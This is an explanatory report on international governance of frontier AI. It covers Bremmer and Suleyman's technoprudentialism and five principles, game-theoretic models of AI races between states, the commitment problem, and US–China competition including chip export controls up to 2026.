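# International governance of frontier AI under competition between states: the race, the regulatory gaps and Bremmer and Suleyman's five principles

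## Bremmer and Suleyman's argument, and the terms needed to follow it

International AI governance is the set of treaties, institutions, standards and informal understandings through which governments try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. Much of the debate concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023, was a frontier model that year but has long since been surpassed.

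In 2023 the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman argued that governing AI would be among the hardest tasks states had ever shared, and they proposed principles for doing it. They published the full version, *The AI Power Paradox*, in Foreign Affairs in August. A much shorter one, *Building Blocks for AI Governance*, followed in December in Finance & Development (F&D), the magazine of the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

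Both men had a stake in the subject. Suleyman had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and in 2023 ran Inflection AI, a start-up that built its own models. In July 2023, Inflection and six other developers made voluntary safety pledges. Bremmer and Suleyman disclose this in the essay and call such pledges welcome but no substitute for binding law. Their proposals would have placed duties on Suleyman's company and given companies like it a place at international summits. Bremmer founded Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, and GZERO Media, which covers international affairs. GZERO Media's *The real risk of AI is how humans use it* discloses that GZERO produces some of its programmes on AI in partnership with Microsoft. Suleyman now heads Microsoft's AI division.

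### The premises and the paradox

The essay does not have the form of a proof, but five premises carry it.

1. AI improves fast, and in ways its makers do not foresee. Bremmer and Suleyman measure the speed in compute, the processing power that goes into training or running a model, which engineers often count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. By their figures the compute behind the most powerful models grew tenfold a year for ten years, and some five-billion-fold in all. Moore's law, the doubling of computing power every two years, would have given a factor of 32 over the same decade. Unpredictability is a separate point. Few people expected that a program trained on raw text would go on to compose music or solve scientific problems.

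2. AI copies cheaply. A trained model is a file of numbers, its parameters or weights, and copying a file costs next to nothing. Llama-1, a model from Meta, leaked onto the internet within days of its launch in 2023. Other developers give their models away. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters its developer has published, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it (Bremmer and Suleyman use the looser term "open-source"). Three years after OpenAI released GPT-3, they report, open-source teams had matched its performance with models less than a sixtieth of its size.

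3. AI is dual-use: it has both military and civilian applications. Software that drives a car can drive a tank, and a system for diagnosing diseases might help someone create one. Uranium enrichment is dual-use as well, but it is complex and expensive, which limits who can attempt it. With AI, generality is what many developers are aiming for, so nobody can easily separate a safe civilian product from a dangerous military one.

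4. States want supremacy in it. On the authors' account, Washington and Beijing each fear the other's lead more than they fear the technology. Each therefore regards a pause as "foolish unilateral disarmament".

5. Private firms control it. Outside China, a handful of companies decide what the models can do, who may use them and where. Bremmer's word for this is "technopolar": an order in which technology companies hold the kind of power in their own domains that once belonged to states. The authors leave open whether those few companies will keep their lead or lose it to a crowd of smaller ones. Either way, they argue, the development happens outside government.

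Bremmer and Suleyman think any one of these features would strain ordinary regulation, and that the combination defeats it. They argue that the political leaders who negotiate rules do not understand the technology, do not own it, and cannot write rules fast enough. They cite the European Union, whose rules for digital platforms took a decade or more and whose AI Act, then in draft, would apply in full only from 2026.

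The "paradox" in the title is that AI poses hard problems and, as it develops, makes them progressively harder to solve. This is partly because a rule that takes three years to write will apply to models its drafters never saw. AI also becomes harder to control as it spreads. Training a frontier model takes many advanced chips, which a government can try to control, but running the finished model takes far fewer, and later models do the same work on cheaper machines. Bremmer and Suleyman add that AI could weaken democracy in some countries, making it harder for them to pass any rules at all. They therefore warn that governments that fail to catch up soon may never do so.

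Eurasia Group's companion sheet, *Technoprudentialism* (2023), words the paradox differently, describing AI as "too powerful to easily govern but also too beneficial to reflexively ban". That trade-off could stay the same for decades, whereas the Foreign Affairs article claims that governing AI gets harder every year, so only its version makes delay a problem in itself.

### Technoprudentialism, the principles and the institutions

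Bremmer and Suleyman call their remedy technoprudentialism, which means finding and reducing AI's risks to global stability without choking off innovation. The idea comes from "macroprudential" supervision in finance, which watches the system as a whole because banks that are sound individually can still bring each other down. Bremmer and Suleyman's models are the IMF, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central bankers, finance ministries and regulators to look for weaknesses in world finance.

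According to Eurasia Group, macroprudential bodies work largely above normal politics because everyone recognises financial stability as too important a public good to fight over. For the analogy to hold, AI governance would have to sit above geopolitics in the same way. Bremmer and Suleyman also argue that Washington and Beijing treat AI as a contest only one side can win, so both governments would have to come to see AI safety roughly as they see financial stability.

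Five principles are meant to guide the effort. Both articles list them, and Eurasia Group's *5 Principles for AI Governance* (2023) attaches a reason to each:

- Precautionary: governments should prevent potentially catastrophic harms before they happen, and developers should carry the burden of proving that their systems are safe.
- Agile: rules should adapt and correct themselves as quickly as the technology changes.
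- Inclusive: everyone whose cooperation regulation needs in practice, technology companies above all, should help to make the rules and sign the agreements.
- Impermeable: the rules should reach every country and every link of the supply chain, with easy entry and costly exit, because one defector could let a dangerous model loose.
- Targeted: each risk should get the tool that suits it, since no single instrument can deal with everything a general-purpose technology does.

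Bremmer and Suleyman would build at least three institutions on these principles. Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) names them. An Intergovernmental Panel on Artificial Intelligence would establish the facts about AI, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. Under an arms control-style regime, the United States, China and their largest technology companies would monitor the spread of dangerous systems. A Geotechnology Stability Board would look for weak points and respond to crises.

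Bremmer put his name to a second list of five principles in the same month as the F&D article, and the two lists are easy to confuse. He sat on the executive committee of the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that the UN Secretary-General convened for twelve months from October 2023 (UN, *Governing AI for Humanity*). When the group released its interim report, Bremmer and three fellow committee members, Carme Artigas, James Manyika and Marietje Schaake, summarised its principles in *What Global AI Governance Must Do*. The principles were that governance should fit the differing risks of different regions, serve the public interest, harmonise the rules now emerging around the world, go together with protection for privacy and personal data, and rest on the UN Charter and human-rights law.

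The UN principles overlap little with the list Bremmer drew up with Suleyman. They concern whom governance should serve and on what legal footing, while the earlier list concerns how a regime must work if it is to contain the technology at all. Precaution and impermeability, both on the earlier list, have no counterpart in the UN one. Both texts call for wider participation, but of different groups. Bremmer and colleagues regret that the voices of the global South are missing, while the inclusion principle in the Foreign Affairs essay is mainly meant to bring in the companies.

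### What the authors have said since

Suleyman's more recent proposals are narrower than those of 2023. In September 2026, on the day he published a code of conduct for Microsoft's own model development, he told Fortune that "now's the time for coordination", by which he meant companies disclosing to responsible third parties how capable their models are (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*). He said that even this faces obstacles, including finding a neutral third party and agreeing on what an evaluator placed inside a company would do. He remains open to state action, and told CNBC that "regulation is not a nasty, dangerous word", according to Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI's 'Hugging Face' incident*.

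The danger Suleyman stresses has also changed. In a Reuters interview carried in Cyprus Mail's *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic's approach to AI consciousness* (2026), he said that controlling a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would be the greatest challenge of the century. Keeping a machine under human control is a different problem from getting governments to agree. By December he was arguing that "if we can't align it we should not build it", as The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) quoted him. To align a system is to make it reliably do what people intend. His position comes close to the precautionary principle, but with the company judging whether its own system is aligned.

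Bremmer has revised one premise of the 2023 argument, that Western companies hold the power while their governments look on. In 2025 he published a sequel to his technopolar thesis, subtitled "The Frightening Fusion of Tech Power and State Power". He introduced it in GZERO Media's *Why governments vs Big Tech is the wrong question*, where he wrote that the trends had accelerated but that reality had turned out messier than he imagined.

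Bremmer has grown more pessimistic about rivalry between states. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, he found "literally zero trust" between the United States and China on AI (GZERO Media, *Ian Bremmer*). In July he argued that rules made by one country alone would not work, partly because start-ups already make wide use of cheap Chinese models (GZERO Media, *Why AI needs a global referee*, 2026). By late September he thought the two powers were heading for confrontation (GZERO Media, *The world isn't governing AI fast enough*, 2026). Since 2023, his greatest fear has been that people will misuse AI, more than that AI will escape their control.

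### How hard is "hardest"?

Bremmer and Suleyman have stated their central claim with varying strength. In F&D they write that governing AI will be "among the international community's most difficult challenges in the coming decades", which leaves room for others just as hard. In Foreign Affairs they call the challenge unlike anything governments have faced, which is a claim about the kind of challenge more than its difficulty. Bremmer went furthest in his own GZERO Media column, *Can we govern AI before it's too late?*, where he wrote that governing AI "may be the greatest governance challenge humanity has ever faced".

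Tharman Shanmugaratnam, the president of Singapore and a veteran of international finance, reached a similar view. In *An Era of Possibility*, a lecture he gave at the IMF in October 2025, he called governing AI "probably the most complex collective action challenge we have" (Shanmugaratnam, 2025). A collective action problem is one in which everybody would gain from a joint effort but each party is tempted to leave the effort to others. In the abridged text he published ten days later, he was more tentative but extended the comparison to past challenges, writing that AI "may be the most complex international challenge we have faced".

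Bremmer and Suleyman support their claim mainly by comparing AI with climate change. Climate policy has one overriding aim, lower emissions, while AI policy has to both encourage innovation and prevent proliferation. One country's cheating can also do more harm with AI. If twenty countries with equal emissions agree to halve them and one cheats, the world still gets 95 per cent of the promised cut. If the same twenty agree to hold back a dangerous model and one releases it, all twenty face the danger. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because everyone's protection depends on the least careful participant.

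The claim depends first on the size of the danger. If AI's harms stayed local or reversible, each country could write its own rules with little need to coordinate. The weakest-link picture must also be accurate. If only a few companies in two countries can build a dangerous model, an agreement among those few would cover most of the risk, unless copies and cheaper imitations spread before anyone can prepare defences. Bremmer and Suleyman expected that spread to take two or three years.

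Cheating would have to be hard to detect. Shanmugaratnam (2026), interviewed by Bremmer at Davos in *AI, the Challenge of Mass Prosperity, and Global Disorder*, said that inspectors can count nuclear warheads but would struggle to count algorithms. They can count chips and data centres, though, and the Foreign Affairs essay proposes that they do. The more such inspections reveal, the more governing AI resembles the arms control that states have managed before. Governments would also have to lack the power, or the will, to command their own companies, since otherwise the companies would not be independent players.

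How hard AI is to govern depends largely on how much the parties are trying to achieve. Shanmugaratnam was fairly hopeful at Davos because he wanted only to rule out the worst uses, such as AI control of nuclear weapons, and let countries compete over the rest. Bremmer and Suleyman want rules that cover the whole globe and the whole supply chain, and the claim that AI is exceptionally hard to govern is far more plausible for a regime on that scale.

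The claim holds only if the rivalry is a commitment problem, in which both governments would be better off with restraint but neither can assure the other that it will keep its word. If both simply value winning above safety, they have no coordination problem, because each is getting what it chose.

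## How rivalry between states can turn into a race that lowers safety

Whether two governments face a commitment problem depends on what each would gain or lose by racing. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to work this out. Researchers have used it since at least 2013 to study race dynamics in AI, in which rivals, each afraid of falling behind, go faster and spend less on safety than they would if they could trust one another.

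### Two games that differ by one number

Suppose two states, A and B, must each decide whether to hold back on a dangerous technology or race to build it. The table gives their payoffs, with A's first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A cannot know what B will do, but racing is the better choice for A either way. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. B can reason the same way. In this prisoner's dilemma, both therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

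Now suppose a state racing alone would risk an accident that hurt it too, lowering its payoff from 4 to 2. A should still race if B races, but if B holds back, A now does better by holding back too, with a payoff of 3 instead of 2. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare.

A's best choice now depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is at least as good as racing when 3p ≥ 1 + p, which is true when p is at least 50 per cent.

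States need different diplomacy in the two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, reassurance is useless, because A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back. The payoffs have to change, for example through a penalty for racing or, if the states deal with each other repeatedly and can detect cheating, the threat of retaliation. In the stag hunt, the states only have to convince each other that they will hold back. An agreement can then last without anyone to enforce it, since neither side gains by breaking it.

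A government that wrongly believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma will race whatever its rival promises, and a rival that was willing to hold back will then race too. One side's reasonable hedging can also look like aggression to the other, as *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out. If a state keeps a reserve programme going in case its rival cheats, the rival may conclude that the state is already cheating.

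### Which game is it?

The common argument that "if we don't build it, they will" treats AI as a prisoner's dilemma, as the forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* explains. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply that the argument undermines itself. People who want the United States to race to superintelligence assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. On those assumptions, Katzke and Futerman argue, a race would make war between great powers and loss of control over the AI more likely, and would weaken liberal democracy. A state that cares most about survival should therefore prefer mutual restraint, but it lacks trust in its rivals.

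That conclusion depends on how bad the danger is compared with the prize. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make the comparison explicit. In their model each of two states either pauses or races, and a racing winner causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time. They measure the cost of a catastrophe as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely. Take two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what building the technology requires. The formulas then give three ranges:

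- If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, racing is best whatever the rival does, and the states are in a prisoner's dilemma.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt.
- Above about 8.9 times, each state pauses even if the other races.

A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If the loser of a safe race gets 30 per cent of what the winner gets, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one state is well ahead, a fourth outcome becomes possible, in which the leader pauses because it expects to win anyway and the other state races because it sees a chance to overtake.

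These boundaries depend on the inputs, and Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent on surveys of expert opinion, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. In their formulas a state that pauses can still win, so pausing is closer to developing with full precautions than to stopping. The paper has not gone through peer review, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium on superintelligence. Still, the model explains how informed people can disagree about which game this is without either side making a logical error. Roussel and colleagues say that even *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, combines both games in a single model.

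### Racing to the precipice

Real governments can decide how careful to be, as well as whether to pause or race. Much of this literature derives from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which the competitors are "teams" that could be companies or states.

Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The probability that the AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level, and if it doesn't work as intended, there is a disaster.

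A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 minus its enmity if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. A team with enmity 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

In the simplest case, every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.4 and the lead stays the same, the safety level rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50 per cent.

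The leader's choice of safety depends on whether the follower would be tempted to overtake. When enmity is 0.4, the leader chooses safety of 0.5. The follower is 0.2 behind, so it must cut its own safety to 0.3 to draw level, and winning would then be worth 0.3 to it. It values a safe win by the leader at 0.6, so letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, which is also 0.3. The follower therefore has nothing to gain by cutting further. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the follower could draw level with safety of 0.4. Winning would then be worth 0.4 to it and losing only 0.36, so it would try to overtake. At enmity 1, the follower gets nothing from the leader's success and will give up almost all its precautions to win, so the leader's safety can be no higher than the size of its lead.

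A team does not know in advance how big its lead will be, so Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk. The table applies their formulas to teams whose capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 2.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
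| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams makes the race safer. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous, because the more competitors there are, the closer the top two are likely to be and the fewer precautions the leader can take. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field.

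More surprisingly, the race can become more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's strength. A team that knows neither cannot tell whether cutting corners would win it the race, so it is reluctant to try. When each team knows only its own strength, a dangerous outcome requires all of them to be weak. When every team knows every team's strength, the second team only has to be close behind the first, which is much more likely. Armstrong and colleagues found that openness can be safer than secrecy, but only when enmity is low and skill matters little.

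### When it helps to know a rival's strength

In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, but real research involves more luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024, Journal of Conflict Resolution) generalizes the model to account for this. Its two states also differ in capability, but the weaker one can win by chance. A parameter called decisiveness measures how reliably a small advantage leads to victory. When decisiveness is zero, both states are equally likely to win, and as it grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 version.

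More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety does more to improve a state's chances of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could say what extra effort would achieve, and American, German and Soviet physicists continued to publish important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. Spending rose sharply, and in 1945 the first test went ahead even though some physicists still worried that it would ignite the atmosphere, which their own calculations had shown to be improbable.

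Decisiveness also determines whether openness about capabilities is dangerous. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety sharply to win. The danger from close rivals is greater in a highly decisive race, so openness is riskier than secrecy there but safer in a less decisive race. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, where enmity is 0.9, openness becomes the riskier option above a decisiveness of about 6. At that level, a state that is 0.2 ahead in performance wins about 77 per cent of the time.

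They match the combinations of information and distance to four historical cases:

| | Rivals close together | Rivals far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities secret | Lower risk: South Africa's nuclear programme | Higher risk: the US–Soviet missile race |
| Capabilities public | Higher risk: the space race | Lower risk: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

The missile race is the most instructive of these. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted, without offering proof, that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, apparently hoping that the Americans would give up. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. In 1961 it discovered that it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The model implies that the Americans might have competed less if the Soviets had really been so far ahead and had shown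 it.

These cases illustrate the theory more than they test it, since they were chosen to fit the four boxes. The missile race was also largely a contest over how many missiles each side had, whereas the model concerns safety in developing something new. The result still matters for AI governance, because rivals can learn how close they are through inspections and disclosure rules. If two states are nearly level and believe that a small lead will decide everything, openness on its own could make them less careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that information has a different use when agreements are possible, because each state can then make its restraint depend on the other's. Their model does not include such agreements.

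Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's mistakes can also cause a disaster. If both states run risky tests during the race, each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so both become less cautious. A careful state will also lower its standards when it faces a careless one. They expect democracies to put more weight on avoiding disasters than autocracies do, so in their model a democracy takes more risk against an autocracy than against another democracy.

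### The commitment problem

In the prisoner's dilemma, both states would sign a treaty to hold back, since it would raise each state's payoff from 1 to 3. But once the treaty was in force, either could raise its own payoff from 3 to 4 by cheating, and each knows the other could too. No world government exists to enforce the treaty, so signing it does not change the payoffs.

In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off. One of his central answers was that states cannot always commit to a settlement when power is shifting between them. A rising state can offer a declining one generous terms today, but it cannot bind itself to honour them once it is stronger. The declining state may then prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Robert Powell later developed the argument and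 stressed large, rapid shifts, because the greater the coming change, the harder it is for any concession made now to compensate for it.

AI could create this problem at several stages, including before any state has won the race. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause that benefits both countries and finds that each still has an incentive to advance in secret. In the model, both countries racing remains a second stable outcome even when monitoring is good enough to make cooperation workable.

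Once a state has won the race, the problem is what it does with its power. A state that is behind would have little reason to cut corners on safety if it trusted the leader to share the benefits and leave it alone. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, its enmity would be low. But the leader cannot prove in advance how it will behave when it no longer needs anyone's cooperation, so enmity can be high even between governments that have no particular ill will toward each other.

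Sharing discoveries in stages might avoid this problem. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Such a pact can be self-enforcing. When the rewards of supremacy are high, however, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

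War, Fearon's original worry, is one of three dangers described in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). A state that races may lose to its rival or provoke a war, and all sides may lose control of the AI they build. The paper argues from existing research and contains no model of its own.

Rendall and colleagues stress that two states might each overestimate their chances in a war because AI capabilities are so hard to count. A race would also encourage governments to automate military decisions, which would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A state that saw its rival's AI improving explosively might even consider a preventive strike. Rendall and colleagues are cautious about this last scenario, because the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons and policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.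 Fearon doubts that even superintelligent AI could neutralise a nuclear deterrent. But Rendall and colleagues observe that complacency about superintelligence, while it makes a preventive war less likely, also makes governments less likely to take loss of control seriously.

### The case for keeping a lead

If a race is already under way, there is a respectable argument for trying to stay well ahead. In the 2013 model, a larger lead directly lowers the risk of disaster. At enmity 1, the risk is 80 per cent when a state is 0.2 ahead and 40 per cent when it is 0.6 ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a practical case for a large lead in 2024. Rendall and colleagues quote him as writing that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that the United States could use part of its lead to make superintelligence safe, and could negotiate an international safety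 regime from a position of strength.

More recent models support part of this. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two competing firms whose risk grows as AI capabilities run further ahead of the available safety measures. In one pattern it describes, the leader advances a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until the safety measures or its rival catches up, while the follower races throughout. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind but needs twelve months to catch a leader that stops completely. About 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and this supply shrinks as the gap closes. Gan describes the figures as a scenario, not as estimates of what any country can do.

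The first of two main replies is that rivals respond. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, chance determines the lead, and nobody can increase it. Actual governments have to build their leads by spending more and moving faster. Their rivals can do the same, so if both adopt a policy of staying ahead, they end up in a race.

A wide gap may also make the laggard reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when a state uses a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, a laggard waits until it has caught up. Emery-Xu and colleagues, describing an earlier version of this work, report that a larger gap increases the risk between intensely hostile rivals and reduces it between less hostile ones. The 2013 formula implies the opposite at high enmity, when a leader most needs its lead to reduce the risk.

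The second reply is that a leader will not necessarily use its lead to improve safety. The leader in the model does so because it knows the exact odds of disaster and stands to lose everything. A real government might think the danger is exaggerated, or prefer to extend its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing Daniel Ellsberg, note that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Rendall and colleagues make the same objection to Aschenbrenner, who in their view assumed that Washington would treat safety as an important goal. They add that his argument also required China to accept an American monopoly without going to war, and that such a monopoly could empower a dictator in the United States.

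Under this formula, states could also raise safety by reducing enmity. Safety equals the lead divided by enmity, so halving enmity raises safety as much as doubling the lead. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, either change raises safety from 0.2 to 0.4. A rival also has no reason to resist a reduction in enmity, though the commitment problem makes it hard to achieve.

### What the models leave out

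Almost all of these models treat a state as a single person with settled aims. But governments contain agencies and parties with their own interests, and an election can reward policies that harm the country in the long run, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the two-state games also leave out private companies, which Bremmer and Suleyman regard as the main actors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two players but acknowledges that the real one may include companies and smaller states, and in the 2013 model adding players generally increases the danger.

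The conclusions also depend heavily on who is assumed to suffer from an accident. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that when a developer ignores safety, only that developer risks a setback. If that were true of AI, other countries would have far less reason to care how carefully a state developed it. In the models that lead to more pessimistic conclusions, a disaster hurts everybody equally.

Roussel and colleagues list several further gaps in their model. The race happens in a single move and ends when one side succeeds, but a real loser might continue and build its own system later, with its own chance of disaster. They also assume both governments agree about how bad losing control would be. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that build up over time and suggests these could create conditions for cooperation.

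Nobody has measured enmity or decisiveness for the United States and China, so the models' percentages are not forecasts. Changing the assumptions can even reverse an effect, as it does for public information and the size of a lead.

Finally, the simpler models assume that a state improves safety by going slower, and only for its own project. But states can also share some safety knowledge with their rivals. No state benefits when a rival loses control of its AI, and Rendall and colleagues argue that this gives each state a reason to share what it learns about preventing such a loss. During the Cold War, the United States similarly shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

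## Whether the United States and China are racing, and what the race is for

Politicians use the phrase "AI race" for at least three contests, and a country can lead in one while trailing in another. The race models assume that two states want the same prize. Bremmer and Suleyman assume this too when they argue that Washington and Beijing treat AI as zero-sum, so that whatever one gains, the other loses.

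The race models describe the contest to build the most capable AI system. Only one country can be ahead at a time, but the value of being ahead is disputed. Coming second by six months could be a disaster if a superintelligent system would give its owner lasting power over everyone else, but the runner-up would lose only some revenue if it can catch up and sell a similar product.

Countries also compete over adoption, meaning how widely their firms, hospitals and ministries use AI. Most of this competition is not zero-sum, since a Chinese factory can use AI to cut waste without leaving an American hospital worse off. The two countries' interests conflict when both want to sell AI to a third country, because a government that has built its services on one supplier's chips and models will not readily switch.

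Military advantage comes closest to being zero-sum, because better weapons on one side make the other less secure. Even so, both sides would lose from a war that neither intended.

### What the two governments say

American officials talk openly about a race. The White House called its July 2025 strategy *Winning the Race*. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, repeated President Trump's promise that "we will win the AI race" in a talk that the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, published as *Pax Silica*. Helberg said that victory required the best technology, American-led systems as the global default, and secure supply chains. Only the first is a contest over the most capable model, since the other two concern market share and dependence.

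Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States led the world in "superintelligence" and opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Under an executive order, American agencies now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so an official who says the United States leads in superintelligence may mean only that American AI is better than other countries' AI.

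China's documents differ in emphasis. The 2017 national plan set a competitive goal, to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but the "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mostly about use. Its headline targets are for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Beijing is more open about military matters, and its 2019 defence white paper describes warfare as moving towards "intelligentised" forms.

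In public, Beijing prefers to talk about cooperation. In its account of the Shenzhen meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, China called for coordination on AI safety and for keeping the technology under human control, and did not mention American chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Such statements are diplomacy and commit Beijing to little. The same is true of American promises of victory, which are addressed largely to voters and Congress.

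The same meeting produced some evidence against the zero-sum reading. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Bessent argued that this had "nothing to do with competition", and said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. His position is coherent, because a government can want to win and still want to avoid an automated war, but such an agreement does not limit either side's models or chips.

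### Money and the measured gap

Private investment in AI in 2024 was about $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, according to Stanford University's AI Index. These figures overstate the American lead in total AI investment, because they leave out much of what the Chinese state spends and what large companies spend on their own data centres. In 2025, Alibaba announced that it would invest 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years.

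The United States and China are much closer in model capability than in AI funding. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch combines many benchmark results into a single index and measures how long China took to match each American level. This method compares only the most capable models that outsiders can test. It does not measure how much either country's economy uses AI, what AI its armed forces have, or what companies have not disclosed.

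China seems furthest behind in chips. Bessent thinks its chipmakers are "probably many years behind", although he was defending American policy when he said so. If he is even roughly right, Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the AI frontier while China's chipmakers were years behind. The laboratories have managed this partly because they have not had to rely on domestic chips.

### The chip controls from 2022 to 2026

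Export controls are national rules that limit the sale of goods abroad. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs them, restricted China's access to advanced computing chips, supercomputer parts and equipment for making advanced semiconductors (summarised by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg in *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*). The limits applied to a chip's speed and the speed of its links with other chips. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, responded with the H800, which had the processing power of its best chip but slower links, and sold it to China legally.

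The bureau closed that route a year later with a rule it said was needed to slow China's military modernisation (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023)). In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and to more chipmaking equipment (Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024)). In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for destinations that accepted security conditions. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and never enforced it.

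Trump then loosened the controls. In December 2025 he said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip well behind its newest, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the bureau stopped presuming that it would deny such licences and began reviewing them case by case (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)). Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what the seller shipped to American customers, a third party had to test the chips in the United States, and a 25 per cent tariff applied to chips that passed through the country on their way to China. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

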